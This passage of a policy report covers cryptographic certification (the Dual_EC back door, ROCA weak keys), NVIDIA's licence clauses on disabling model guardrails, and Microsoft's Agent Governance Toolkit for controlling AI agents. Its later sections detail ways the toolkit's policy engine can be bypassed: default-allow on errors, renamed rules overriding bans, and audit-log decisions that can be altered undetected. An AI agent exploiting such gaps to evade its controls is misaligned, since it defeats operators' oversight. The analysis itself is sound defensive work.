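The x-coordinate of *s*P is the next secret, so anyone who can compute it can predict everything the generator will produce from then on. Nobody knows a practical way to work out *d* from P and Q alone, but whoever chose the two points could have picked *d* first and used it to calculate one point from the other.

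Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, of Microsoft, pointed this out in 2007. The US National Security Agency had promoted the algorithm, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the agency knew *d*. No one has publicly proved that it did. Meanwhile, companies sold validated modules that contained the algorithm.

These modules could pass their tests because they followed the standard. A developer who replaced P and Q with safer points would have closed the suspected back door, but the module's answers would no longer have matched the server's. A conformance suite for email agents could likewise fail an engine whose maker had corrected a bad official rule.

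The remedy is to withdraw the standard. In April 2014, seven years after the public warning, NIST told users to move to another generator. Withdrawal can take effect quickly once someone decides on it. At the end of 2017, NIST stopped accepting an older way of encrypting one key with another. It announced that it would move certified modules using the old method to its historical list. Vendors could update their paperwork without changing the module, but this option ended after June 2018 for modules already on the list.

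### ROCA: weak keys from certified chips

The standard was sound in the second case, but a chipmaker's shortcut was not. An RSA key depends on two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*. The public key contains their product, and anyone who can split the product back into *p* and *q* has the private key. A good generator picks the primes at random. To save time, a library from the German chipmaker Infineon built them to a pattern:

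*p* = *k* × M + (65537^*a* mod M)

M is the product of many small primes, and it was so large that *k* and *a* left far fewer possible primes than a random choice would have. The pattern also shows in the public key, because the product of two such primes has the same remainder on division by M as another power of 65537. Anyone can therefore recognise a weak key almost at once.

Nemec and colleagues published an attack called ROCA in 2017. They estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key, a common size, would take less than 100 years on one processor core, or about four days if the work were divided among 10,000 cores. They confirmed about 760,000 weak keys and thought the real number could be a hundred to a thousand times higher. The chips that generated these keys had certificates under FIPS 140-2 and under Common Criteria, an international security scheme.

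Estonia had put the chips in about 750,000 identity cards, which its citizens used to sign documents and reach public services online. In November 2017 the government suspended the cards' digital certificates until their holders updated them.

Every weak key encrypted and signed correctly, and *p* and *q* were prime. The fault was in how the generator chose the primes, and only someone studying its design or a large sample of its keys was likely to notice. A policy engine that writes new rules for each request, as *Sapien* does, could have a similar fault. Each rule set might pass when tested alone, even though the generator keeps leaving the same gap.

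The test requirements can also introduce faults. 808bits describes a YubiKey, a small login device, whose certified version was weaker than the ordinary one because the self-tests that FIPS requires caused a flaw.

### Patching a certified version

A certificate covers an exact version of a module, tested in named environments. Security advice is to install patches promptly, but NIST acknowledges that a patch can change the module or its environment, leaving a configuration that is no longer validated. NIST calls this a dilemma for federal users.

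For example, OpenSSL fixed its timing flaw in version 3.1.8, but one of its active certificates covers version 3.1.2 of the module until March 2030. A customer can install the fix and stop using the certified version, or keep the certified version and follow OpenSSL's workaround, which is to avoid making ECDSA signatures wherever an attacker could be running programs in the same data centre. That would be hard in a public cloud, where anyone can rent a machine.

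OpenSSL reduces the problem by keeping the certified code in a separate component. Of 87 vulnerabilities on its list in August 2026, it marks only nine as definitely affecting that component, so users can usually patch the rest of the library and keep the certificate. A policy engine could likewise have a small certified core, with the code that connects it to email and databases outside. Separating the code doesn't help every customer, because some manufacturers build OpenSSL into their own programs, as Hurst (2026) points out in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* Updating the copy on the customer's computer doesn't update those programs.

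Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* examined 415 validated modules and found no recorded public update for 324 of them (78%) after their first validation. Some of these modules may not have needed a fix, and some vendors may have shipped one without recording it, so this isn't a count of unpatched vulnerabilities. Peter Hesse, commenting on the article, blames rules that send a vendor back to the queue whenever it changes the code. He suggests that NIST rerun its automated tests after each fix and publish how out of date each certificate is.

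NIST (2016) generally recommends patching first to deal with a known risk quickly, then sending the new version through an expedited review. *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020), by the testing laboratory atsec, explains how this worked under FIPS 140-2. If the patch fixed a publicly listed vulnerability, the laboratory ran the relevant regression tests, NIST waived its fee, and the certificate kept its old expiry date. If more than 30% of the security-relevant parts had changed, the module needed a completely new validation.

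The shop's licence has no such route, so a shop that finds a flaw in its engine has to leave it unfixed while the tests run. The licence could let the shop deploy an urgent fix immediately, provided it passes the test suite within, say, 14 days. Certificates for AI products also have to specify when a change requires a new test.

### The queue for a certificate

The server checks algorithms quickly, but people review the rest. Celi and colleagues report that testing and validation have recently taken up to two years, and blame a staff shortage as well as incomplete and ambiguous submissions. In October 2025 slides from the testing laboratory Lightship Security, Lawlor (2025) counted 236 modules in process and estimated that the whole programme had around 15 people. The slides included a forecast of a six-month queue by the end of 2025 and no queue by mid-2026.

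A module can spend most of its time on NIST's list waiting for a review to start. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* tracks an Amazon security module that spent 377 days on the list from May 2025. It waited for 329 of those days, and the review and exchange of comments took the other 48.

The delay has slowed the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. OpenSSL released a version with the new algorithms in April 2025, and OpenSSL (2025) announced in October that it had submitted a module for validation. The certificate came in November 2026, 19 months after the release. Hurst found that by December, only 23 of 854 module records under the current standard, FIPS 140-3, covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two main post-quantum algorithms.

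NIST first tried issuing interim certificates, which last two years instead of five. *The NCCoE's Automation of CMVP*, from atsec, says these certificates give less assurance because the review is less rigorous. Lawlor says they did not shorten waiting times much.

In NIST's automation project, a server lists the evidence that a particular kind of module needs, checks that the laboratory's files are complete and in the right format, and gives immediate feedback before the formal review. NIST has been building this into its working system during 2026. A person will still check that the submission makes sense, for example that nobody has entered a network switch as a software module. The project has so far dealt only with first submissions. It has left submissions that just fix a known vulnerability, which most need a fast answer, to later phases.

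The backlog has shrunk. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, counted 285 modules in active review in July 2026. NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 181 on 30 November. Of the 13 listed as waiting for a review to start, eight had reached that stage in November, but four had been there since 2025. The list gives no average wait. According to *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026), one maker submitted a module with post-quantum algorithms on 19 May. That module was still in the comment stage more than six months later.

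### The end of FIPS 140-2

The backlog mattered more because NIST had set 21 September 2026 as the date when all remaining certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, would move to its historical list. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) covered the change that day. Under NIST's rules, agencies may keep using historical modules in existing systems but should not buy them for new ones.

As the deadline approached, many cloud providers were still waiting for their replacement modules to be validated. FedRAMP let them switch to a module that already had a FIPS 140-3 certificate, stay on the old one, or move early to a new one that was still under review. Providers that chose either of the last two options had to record the risk as an open vulnerability. FedRAMP said it "cannot and will not" make the decision for them.

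So the government did not make every service with an expired certificate shut down. The owner of a widely used policy engine could do the same when it releases a new version of its conformance suite, by requiring new customers to pass immediately and letting existing customers keep running with a record that they have not yet passed. But it would need to set a deadline for existing customers, or some would never take the new test.

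## AI model licences that end when safeguards are removed

The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes AI models for anyone to download. During 2025, its standard model licence ended automatically if a user disabled a safety guardrail. This was simpler than the system for cryptographic modules, which must pass a laboratory's tests before a federal agency can buy them. NVIDIA's licence included no test of the guardrail, and by the end of the year the company had written a new licence without the termination clause.

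Other developers use Responsible AI Licences, which restrict what people may do with a model. Both kinds of licence depend on the developer's rights in the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. It is doubtful whether copyright covers weights.

### The guardrail that came with Cosmos

Cosmos is a family of NVIDIA models that generate realistic video for developing robots and other machines. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 1.0 Guardrail* describes the safety-control software that comes with the models. A blocklist catches prompts containing certain keywords, a classifier labels the frames of a generated video as safe or unsafe, and a filter blurs any face larger than 20 by 20 pixels. The guardrail allows the prompt "A dog is playing with a ball" and blocks "A man wearing only socks". NVIDIA warns that the guardrail can classify offensive content as safe.

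The licence on the same page, dated 6 January 2025, ended a user's rights if they bypassed or disabled a guardrail or reduced its efficacy. It also covered the guardrail's "hyperparameters", which would probably include the 20-pixel threshold. If so, a company that raised the threshold to 40 pixels would have lost its licence. A company that replaced NVIDIA's face filter with a better one would also have lost its licence, because it would have had to disable NVIDIA's. The clause therefore applied to changes that improved the filtering as well as those that weakened it, much as a FIPS certificate can tie a customer to an unpatched version.

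### From a strict clause to none

NVIDIA published the first version of its Open Model License in June 2024. That version prohibited illegal uses, such as illegal surveillance and harassment, but did not mention guardrails. The later texts differ as follows:

| Date of text | Licence | What happens if a user disables a guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2024 | NVIDIA Open Model License | Nothing specified |
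| 6 January 2025 | NVIDIA Open Model License | The user's rights end |
| 28 April 2025 | NVIDIA Open Model License | The user's rights end |
| 23 September 2025 | NVIDIA Open Model License | The user's rights end unless there is a similar replacement |
| 24 October 2025 | NVIDIA Open Model License | The user's rights end unless there is a similar replacement |
| 15 December 2025 | NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License | Nothing specified |
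| 2 April 2026 | NVIDIA Open Model Agreement | Nothing specified |

NVIDIA (2025) kept the strict wording in April, but by September the terms for a later model, given in NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2-2B*, allowed replacement guardrails. Under the full October text (NVIDIA, 2025), users lose their rights if they disable a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case", so a company could now install a better filter and keep its licence.

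In its December licence for Nemotron, a family of models for AI agents, NVIDIA (2025) dropped the guardrail clause and made the permission irrevocable, except that users lose it if they file a lawsuit claiming that the model or its output infringes a patent or copyright. NVIDIA (2026) used the same terms in its April agreement. The older licence had also let NVIDIA update the terms to comply with new laws, and users had to accept the update or stop using the model. If a law had begun to require safety tests, NVIDIA could have added them to existing licences. The new licences have no such provision.

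None of these texts explains why the clause disappeared. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, announced that NVIDIA would use the foundation's OpenMDW-1.1 licence for future releases of four model families, including Nemotron and Cosmos. This licence has no guardrail clause either. NVIDIA's Kari Briski described the aim as "a simpler, more consistent standard for open models", and the announcement did not mention guardrails. NVIDIA may have found the clause ineffective, or customers may have disliked it, but the public statement doesn't favour either explanation.

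### Which models still carry the clause

NVIDIA did not apply the Nemotron licence to every model at once. It released Nemotron 3 Super in March 2026, three months after writing that licence. VentureBeat's *Nvidia's new open weights Nemotron 3 Super* reports that the model still came out under the October 2025 terms, including the guardrail clause. NVIDIA (2026) now lists the model under the Nemotron licence, but the page for a packaged version, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B*, refers users to the older one.

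An undated NVIDIA overview still lists the Open Model License, alongside the open-source Apache licence, for the company's Isaac GR00T robotics, BioNeMo biology and Earth-2 weather models. The clause ending the licence when safeguards are removed may therefore still apply in robotics and biology, where removing a safeguard could do serious harm. Another NVIDIA page, describing Cosmos, still gives the strict version of the clause, with no exception for users who replace the safeguard.

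Some of this confusion comes from how NVIDIA publishes its terms. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a guide to the Nemotron family, counts at least six licences across the family and finds three different ones named for one document-reading model. For several models, the download includes only a link to the licence, so NVIDIA could change the text without leaving any record in the model's files. A user whose rights can all end automatically needs to know exactly which text applies. The clause for the shop's email engine avoided this problem by naming a version of the test suite and listing the hash of the rule set.

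### Who decides what is similar

The October text does not specify how to measure similarity or who judges it. Users have to decide for themselves, and if NVIDIA disagrees, the dispute goes to the courts in Santa Clara County, California.

Suppose a company uses Cosmos to make training videos for warehouse robots and replaces NVIDIA's face filter with its own, which works better in dim light. On 1,000 test images, NVIDIA's filter misses 80 faces, 10 of them in profile. The new filter misses 50, 40 of them in profile. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether the licence has ended, because the new filter misses fewer faces overall but four times as many in profile.

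A conformance suite could have settled this in advance. NVIDIA could have published a set of images with a maximum number of misses for each kind of face, and accepted any filter within those limits. But the only performance measure NVIDIA gives for the Cosmos guardrail is "Human Evaluation", so a replacement has no published score to match.

The words "appropriate for your use case" are harder to apply. A company whose videos show only shelves and boxes has no use for a face filter and should presumably be free to remove it, but the clause seems to require a similar guardrail in its place.

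A company that guesses wrong gets no warning and no time to correct the mistake. Mitchell (2023), a lawyer, criticised an earlier NVIDIA model licence in *NVIDIA Prismer License* for having no cure provision: "If you break the rules, your license goes poof." Sun's contract with Microsoft was too lenient, allowing a year to cure even a deliberate breach. A licensor could instead require the user to restore the guardrail immediately and allow the user a few weeks to show that its replacement works.

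NVIDIA has kept the rule about lawsuits in all these versions. It is much easier to apply because a lawsuit is public and has a filing date, so both sides can tell whether and when the licence ended. A licensee can disable a guardrail without the licensor knowing, and people can disagree about whether the replacement is good enough. A licence that depends on a dated test result would work more like the lawsuit rule, provided that the licensor receives the result.

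### Users who already have the weights

NVIDIA promotes Nemotron for use on customers' own computers, including ones with no connection to outside networks. A company that has downloaded the weights is technically able to keep running them after its licence ends, and the licence doesn't require it to report what it has changed.

NVIDIA might learn of a breach if someone published a modified model or an employee complained. It might also see an output that the guardrail should have blocked, but this would be weak evidence because even an unmodified guardrail misses some content. People must share their contact details before downloading the Cosmos guardrail, which gives NVIDIA a list of possible users. But the licence allows them to pass copies to others, who may never appear on the list.

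NVIDIA has more control over customers who depend on its services than over hobbyists with downloaded copies of its models, because it can withdraw those services. It offers free access to Nemotron models on its own servers, where it could run a guardrail itself and cut off anyone who tried to get round it. Companies that deploy the models through its packaged software need a separate licence, with a list price of $4,500 a year for each graphics processor they manage themselves.

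If NVIDIA did discover a breach, the licence's wording would help it in court because it makes the user's rights "explicitly conditioned" on full compliance. Sun's contract never made rights conditional on its compatibility tests. NVIDIA could have a stronger infringement claim over a safeguard inside the model than over safety-control software outside it. A user who retrains a model to ignore its safety training has copied and altered the weights, whereas one who switches off a separate filter may have copied nothing new.

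### Responsible AI Licences

A Responsible AI Licence, or RAIL, lets people use and change a model but forbids certain uses. Anyone who passes on the model, or a new model built from it, must impose the same restrictions on the next user. For example, a laboratory might release a language model under terms that forbid using it for harassment. If a start-up adapts the model for customer service and sells it to an online shop, the start-up's contract with the shop must forbid harassment too, even though the laboratory and the shop have never dealt with each other.

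The first NVIDIA licence listed forbidden uses but had weaker requirements for passing that list on. Anyone who distributed the original model had to include the licence, but could choose different terms for a model they had built from it.

Restrictions in a model's licence can apply to models built from it. Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, one of NVIDIA's current guardrails, checks text and images for 24 categories of unsafe content. NVIDIA made it by further training Google's Gemma 3, so companies that install it have to follow Google's terms of use and list of prohibited uses. OpenMDW, the licence NVIDIA chose, also applies but adds no use restrictions of its own.

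This works only if each developer in the chain records the terms. NVIDIA's guide names both sets of terms for the guardrail, but it also reports that some compressed versions of Nemotron models carry only the licence label "other". A customer whose software scans these labels would learn nothing about the terms from "other". If a company can lose track of licences for its own models, a restriction could easily disappear from the records after several unrelated developers have adapted a model.

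A RAIL and a guardrail clause also address different problems. A user can obey every restriction on use and still run the model without a safety filter, which could let a customer trick it into revealing private data. A user can also keep every filter and use the model for a forbidden purpose that the filters don't detect. A licensor that wants to prevent both problems would need both kinds of term.

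### The conflict with open source

Open-source licences may not discriminate against any field of use, which is why Apache rejected Sun's limits on Java. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, similarly defines open-source AI as a system that people are free to use, study, modify and share. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) concludes that the terms of Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) are incompatible with this definition. A licence that requires users to keep a guardrail would also be incompatible, because it limits how they can modify the system.

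Developers who want restrictions can give up the "open-source" label and call their models "open-weight", but a restrictive licence could endanger any legal advantage that the EU's AI Act gives to open-source models. According to the blog, the Act's definition is close to OSI's and also requires terms that allow use and modification.

Some commentators consider OSI's approach too conservative. The blog contrasts it with the Model Openness Framework, a more modular scheme. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) go further and reject the idea that AI must be either open or closed, which they trace to open-source software. They accept that openness allows independent oversight and brings in start-ups and researchers, but warn that it can save adversaries years of work. If different parts of a system can be open to different degrees, a developer could release a model freely and attach a test requirement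 only to its policy engine. Researchers could still study the model, but the requirement would not restrict people who run it without the engine.

Some well-known developers are moving to less restrictive licences. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) asked OSI, on behalf of the Linux Foundation, to approve the OpenMDW-1.1 licence. He reported that by August 2026 NVIDIA had used it for 19 models and Arcee AI had moved six models to it. These cases show that licences with safety conditions have to compete with licences that require almost nothing of users. Dolan chose the examples to support his application, so they don't show how common restrictive licences are.

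Another objection is that companies should not write such rules at all. A developer that forbids "harmful" uses decides what counts as harm for everyone downstream, and the people affected have no vote and often no appeal. One reply is that developers need not share their work, so they may attach conditions when they do, and users who dislike the conditions can choose another model. This reply is much weaker if one company's model or policy engine becomes hard to avoid. A published test makes the rules less vague, because users can check in advance what they have to do, but the company still chooses the test.

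### Does copyright cover a model's weights?

US copyright protects original expression by human authors. Programmers write the code that trains a model, so it can qualify like any other program. The model's weights are different because nobody chooses the individual numbers. A training program starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them billions of times to reduce the model's errors.

The best argument for copyright in model weights is that people make creative choices that affect them, such as selecting the training data, designing the model and judging examples of its answers. The argument against is that these choices affect the weights only through an automatic process that optimises for accuracy, so the people who make them influence the weights but don't author them. If courts accept the argument against copyright, a user who breaks a model licence may be breaking a contract without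 infringing copyright in the weights.

Other rights fill only part of the gap. A patent may cover a method the model uses, but only if the invention is new and someone applies for the patent. Trade secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, which is hard to claim for weights anyone can download. European law gives some protection to databases, but a set of weights does not much resemble a collection of searchable records.

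A contract can bind the person who clicks "accept". If that person posts the weights on a file-sharing site, a stranger can download them without seeing or agreeing to any terms. The developer could sue the original user, if it can identify them, but it might have no claim against the stranger unless it owns some right in the weights.

OpenMDW deals with this uncertainty by granting permission under every right that might apply. As TechTarget's *A legal minefield* explains, the licence covers copyright, patents, databases and trade secrets in a single file. This works well for a permissive licence, because a developer loses nothing by waiving a right it never had. It doesn't help a developer who wants to restrict users, because withdrawing permission has no effect if the users never needed it.

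Copyright gives a licensor more control over the shop's policy engine than over a model. People wrote the engine's code, so copyright almost certainly protects it, and a licensor could withhold permission to copy it. This advantage is smaller if the engine relies on a trained classifier, as the Cosmos guardrail does, because a user could write new code around the classifier's weights and argue that no copyrighted part remained.

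### A proposal for a viral safety licence

In *A Viral License for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ivan Vendrov and Nat Kozak suggested spreading AI safety terms through a rule similar to the GPL's. The GPL requires anyone who distributes a program containing GPL code to release the whole program under the GPL. Under the suggested rule, anyone who built on the licensed code or models would have to publish the result under the same licence or a stricter one.

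The proposal was a list of possible terms, with no draft licence. Developers might have to:

- accept an outside safety audit;
- follow a fixed list of practices, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave;
- show a model to an independent safety researcher before release, or give the community a week's warning;
- share part of their earnings if they became extremely successful;
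- stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), and help it instead.

Vendrov and Kozak reasoned that AI research builds heavily on earlier code and trained models, most of which came with permissive licences. If researchers attached safety terms to enough of this work, the developers of the first AGI would be more likely to have accepted those terms. They also pointed out that courts around the world had made large companies comply with the GPL and pay damages. But owners of GPL-licensed code can often find it by examining a product that a company distributes. Outsiders have much more difficulty telling whether a company tested its model properly, especially if the company never releases the model.

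One commenter saw the GPL's history as evidence against the plan. Large companies take great care to avoid GPL software, often by writing their own closed versions, and the commenter said use of the licence had fallen sharply over the previous decade. Big technology companies also have the data and engineers to replace most AI software. The plan has the same weakness as the shop's licence does when a free policy engine is available, except that a substitute for the AI software costs money to build.

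Vendrov replied that the GPL threatens a company's whole business because it can force the company to give away its code, while most of the proposed safety terms would add only a small cost. Another commenter agreed that companies could keep all their profits if they followed the safety rules, and added that none of the major ones wants to cause human extinction. The first commenter accepted that the comparison was hasty, and suggested that even an unenforceable licence would put a reminder about safety at the top of every project.

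The reply is convincing for light requirements, such as a week's notice before release, but less so for an audit that could delay a product by months or a promise to stop competing. A company can agree that safety matters and still prefer software that leaves the decision to its own managers. Vendrov and Kozak themselves asked, as a question for research, whether such licences would deter friendly developers without affecting malicious ones.

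Someone would also have to decide who had broken the licence. A commenter doubted that anyone could turn broad principles into terms clear enough for a company's lawyer to apply. Vendrov and Kozak had suggested that a committee of respected people from AI safety and policy could maintain an automated "alignment benchmark" and run new code against it instead of judging every case by hand. This conformance suite for the licence would give the lawyer a definite result, but the committee would first have to agree on what a safe system does and write tests for it.

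It would also have to keep changing the tests, because many safety measures have not been invented yet. Vendrov and Kozak therefore considered a rule that would apply the newest version of the licence to everything released under older versions. They expected this to put people off, perhaps enough to make the licence impractical. In the comments, Vendrov called it the only term that might worry companies as much as the GPL does, since it could give an outside group too much control over their future.

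## Microsoft's conformance tests for AI agent controls

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software that controls what AI agents may do. It has a detailed conformance suite, but anyone may use the code whether or not their version passes. NVIDIA's guardrail clause, by contrast, could end a user's licence but came with no test. An engine can pass Microsoft's suite even if the rules it applies forbid nothing.

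### The toolkit and its control specification

Microsoft (2026) released the toolkit in April under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code if they keep the copyright notice. The company said that no single vendor should control agent governance and that it hoped to move the project to a foundation. The consultancy Rubinlake reported in its review, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, that the move had not happened by version 4.1.0 and that the software was still a public preview that might change in ways that break existing installations.

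The toolkit's policy engine does the same job as the online shop's. Other parts of the toolkit give agents cryptographic identities, limit their privileges and log decisions.

A newer part, the Agent Control Specification (ACS), will become the policy layer in version 5.0 of the toolkit. ACS itself is at version 0.3.1-beta. In announcing it, Microsoft argued that companies scatter their rules across prompts, application code and the hooks of particular agent frameworks. Policy languages such as Cedar and Rego can decide whether to allow a request, but they don't define when an agent's software should ask. ACS defines eight points for this:

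1. when the agent starts;
2. when input arrives;
3. before a call to the model;
4. after the model responds;
5. before a tool runs;
6. after the tool returns a result;
7. before the final output leaves the agent;
8. when the agent shuts down.

At each interception point, the host (the program that runs the agent) sends ACS a snapshot of the situation. ACS arranges this into a structured input for the policy. The input identifies the interception point and the item to check, such as a tool's arguments, and includes the full snapshot, any findings from classifiers or other services, and the tool's name and security labels.

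The policy then returns one of the five verdicts listed in Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*: allow, warn, deny, escalate or transform. "Warn" lets the action go ahead with a warning, and "transform" replaces the content, for example with a redacted version. "Escalate" sends the action to an approver, and the host must block it if no approver is available. The specification also requires controls to fail closed, which means blocking the action if the check itself fails.

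ACS keeps no memory between calls. Suppose the shop forbids its agent to email outsiders after reading a confidential file. The rule works only if the host records that the agent read the file and includes this in the next snapshot. ACS also relies on the host to carry out the verdict, so a test of ACS alone can't show that the host blocked a forbidden email.

### The email agent

Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* shows how to stop an agent from emailing external recipients. The developer writes a manifest, a file that connects rules to interception points. The tutorial's manifest applies a rule called `email_policy`, written in Rego, before each tool call and specifies where in the snapshot ACS can find the tool's name and arguments.

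Suppose the agent tries to send "Hello." to partner@example.net. The host puts the request in a snapshot, and ACS passes the tool's name and arguments to the rule. The rule checks that a tool is about to run, that the tool is `send_email`, and that the recipient's address ends in "@example.net". All three are true, so ACS returns "deny" with the reason `external_recipient_blocked`, and the host never runs the email tool. A message to customer@example.com goes through, but if it contains a tracking token, ACS first replaces its text with a redacted version.

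The same manifest should work in any supported programming language. In its announcement, Microsoft shows a Python host and a Node host reaching the same verdict on a similar email, and says automated tests check that the .NET and Rust versions agree.

The tutorial's rule treats only example.net as external and allows everything else by default, so a message to a private Gmail account would go through. The rule reads only the "to" field, so it would miss a blind copy, as the shop's earlier rule did. It would also miss partner@EXAMPLE.NET, because its comparison is case-sensitive, though case doesn't matter in email domains. The rule is only a teaching example, but a real one could have the same faults, and every conforming engine would reproduce them exactly.

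In one faulty case, the email should still be blocked. An email to example.net that contains a tracking token matches both the deny rule and the redact rule. Rego treats two different answers from such rules as an error, so ACS should fail closed and block the email. The log would then show a runtime error as the reason, which might confuse whoever investigates.

### Three levels and six baseline requirements

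Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* sets three levels, each of which includes the one before:

| Level | What it covers | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Policy engine and audit log | Any claim of conformance |
| Standard | Also agent identities, signed messages, tool connections and links to agent frameworks | Large organisations |
| Advanced | Also privilege levels, performance limits and signing keys in secure hardware | Regulated industries |

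The Advanced level is for cases where a regulator or business partner can't simply trust the company running the agent. The Baseline level has six requirements, and each leaves something that a test of the engine could miss:

| Baseline requirement | What a test can observe | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept every tool call before it runs | The engine decides before the test's tool runs | A tool that a developer connected by another route |
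| Give the same decision for the same input and rules | Repeated requests get the same answer | A decision that is wrong every time |
| Return only five permitted decisions | The value that the engine returns | A host that ignores the decision |
| Keep a tamper-evident log | Verification fails after someone changes an old entry | An action that never entered the log |
| Deny when evaluation fails | A forced error leads to a denial | A kind of failure that the tester didn't cause |
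| Stop lower-level policies from weakening a ban | An attempted override has no effect | A ban that nobody wrote |

Published test counts differ because some include all the toolkit's software tests. Microsoft reported more than 9,500 tests at launch. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, an outside summary of version 3.7.0, reports more than 13,000, of which 992 are conformance tests. It lists 68 conformance tests for the policy engine and 157 for the audit log, so a Baseline claim is based on 225 conformance tests.

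The number of specifications is also unclear. Microsoft's conformance guide describes nine test files, one for each specification, but the site menu on Microsoft's *Changelog* lists ten. None of the nine files is named after the tenth specification, which covers messages between agents. The Standard level requires agents to sign these messages and detect replayed ones, so either another file tests this or the suite leaves it out.

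Each test's name includes the section of the specification it covers, so a developer whose engine fails a test can look up the rule it broke. This helps only if the specifications agree with each other, and they conflict in several places.

### Where the specifications conflict

The third Baseline requirement says that an engine must return exactly the listed decisions and no others. Microsoft's documents give four different lists:

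| Document | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Baseline requirement | Allow, deny, modify, step up, defer |
| Policy engine specification | Allow, deny, audit, block |
| Audit specification | Allow, deny, escalate, warn |
| Agent Control Specification | Allow, warn, deny, escalate, transform |

Some of these may be different names for the same thing. For instance, "step up" seems to mean asking a person for approval, as "escalate" does. But an engine that returns "audit", as the policy engine specification requires in some cases, breaks the Baseline rule as written. Whoever writes the test has to choose a list, and engines then have to meet that list in practice.

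The rules on failure conflict in a more dangerous way. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft dated 16 May, lets an engine consult an outside program, such as Cedar, when none of its own rules match. Under one section, if every outside program returns an error, the engine applies the default action, which is "allow" unless the customer changes it. Under a later section, the engine denies the request whenever it has trouble communicating with such a program. If the shop writes its rule about recipients in Cedar and Cedar breaks down, the agent can email anyone under the first section but no one under the second.

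Missing information can also let an action through, because the specification treats a condition about a missing field as false, not as an error. If the shop's rule blocks any email whose recipient domain differs from the shop's, and the host doesn't supply the recipient domain, the rule doesn't match. The engine then applies its default and allows the email instead of failing closed.

The protection for bans has two gaps. In one of Microsoft's examples, a company's main policy has a rule called `no-delete`, with priority 200, that stops agents from deleting resources. A developer's folder contains a rule with the same name and priority 300 that allows deletion. The engine must discard the developer's rule because a lower-level policy may not override a ban.

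If the developer calls the rule `dev-delete` instead, the agent can delete resources. Under the specification, the engine keeps rules with new names, sorts all the rules by priority and applies the first one that matches, which here is `dev-delete`. But under another section, a ban from any source blocks the action, and an engine can't follow both instructions. The developer could also write `inherit: false` in the folder's policy, which removes the main policy, including its bans, before the merge begins. A test of only the same-name override would miss both problems.

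The audit log is weaker than its description suggests. Each entry contains a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry should break the chain. But according to Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, each hash covers only nine fields, which don't include the policy decision, the matching rule or the policy version. Unless an entry repeats those details in a hashed field, someone could change a recorded "allow" to "deny" without breaking the chain. Microsoft warns that the hash doesn't protect the policy version and four other fields, and plans to include them in version 1.1.

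Someone who controls the whole log could still rewrite an entry and recalculate every later hash. Storing the latest hash with an outsider would expose this, but the toolkit doesn't yet do so. TRACE, a separate format that Microsoft recommends alongside the toolkit, would give a licensor better proof of which rules were in force. A TRACE record has one signature covering the policy version, a measurement of the hardware and a transcript of the tool calls, and an outsider can check it.

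These conflicts would be more serious in a licence than they are in a draft. If the shop lost its licence for failing one of these tests, it could point to another section that its engine had followed. Java's licensees could challenge a faulty test, and a licence based on Microsoft's suite would need a similar procedure.

### How a company claims conformance

To claim conformance, a company runs the suite for its chosen level and confirms every test passes. It then submits a change to the project's public list of adopters, giving its name, the level, a link to the results and a person to contact. Microsoft requires at least one deployment, which can be an evaluation. For a private system, the company can show its results to the project's maintainers under a confidentiality agreement. A company claiming the Advanced level must also provide evidence from the secure hardware and a sample of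 the audit log.

This is self-attestation, because the procedure doesn't require an independent laboratory or a second run of the tests, though the maintainers can look at the evidence before they accept an entry. The published commands install Microsoft's own Python packages and run the test files that come with them. They include no step for connecting a different engine, so a company with its own engine would probably have to adapt the tests. Sun forbade its Java licensees to change the test harness.

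Microsoft's own entries show why a second check would help. The company lists its .NET version at the Standard level but mentions only the policy engine and identity tests. For its TypeScript version, also listed at Standard, it mentions those tests and the ones for tool connections. It doesn't mention the audit tests for either version, though even the Baseline level requires them. Both versions may have passed the unlisted tests, but a buyer can't tell from the entries.

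Few outsiders have claimed conformance so far. The conformance guide lists four community implementations, two at Standard and two at Baseline. Microsoft's *Adopters* invites organisations to add their names and so help the project gain "momentum and credibility". Its first three entries under production use are two Microsoft teams and a company called Dayos.

The procedure sets no penalty for a false claim. The maintainers could presumably delete the entry, and a customer who relied on the claim might sue for breach of contract or misleading advertising, but the company would keep its right to use the code under the MIT licence. Claims also have no expiry date, unlike permission to use the Certified Kubernetes mark. A claim under version 1.0 stays valid for the specifications it covered even after version 2.0 appears.

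The Cloud Native Computing Foundation has a separate conformance programme for running AI on Kubernetes. It gives vendors more incentive to take part, because those that qualify can use a mark. The programme also relied on self-assessment when the foundation last described it. The mark concerns portability, meaning whether AI software that runs on one Kubernetes platform will run on another. It does not cover whether an agent protects data such as customer records.

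The licence for QODIQA, a self-published specification from 2026, separates certified claims from self-attested ones. Microsoft's list would be clearer with the same distinction, since "conformant" could suggest to a buyer that someone other than the maker had checked the product. But a licence can only bind companies that accept it, and they have little reason to accept a new specification's terms unless customers ask them to.

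### An engine that allows everything

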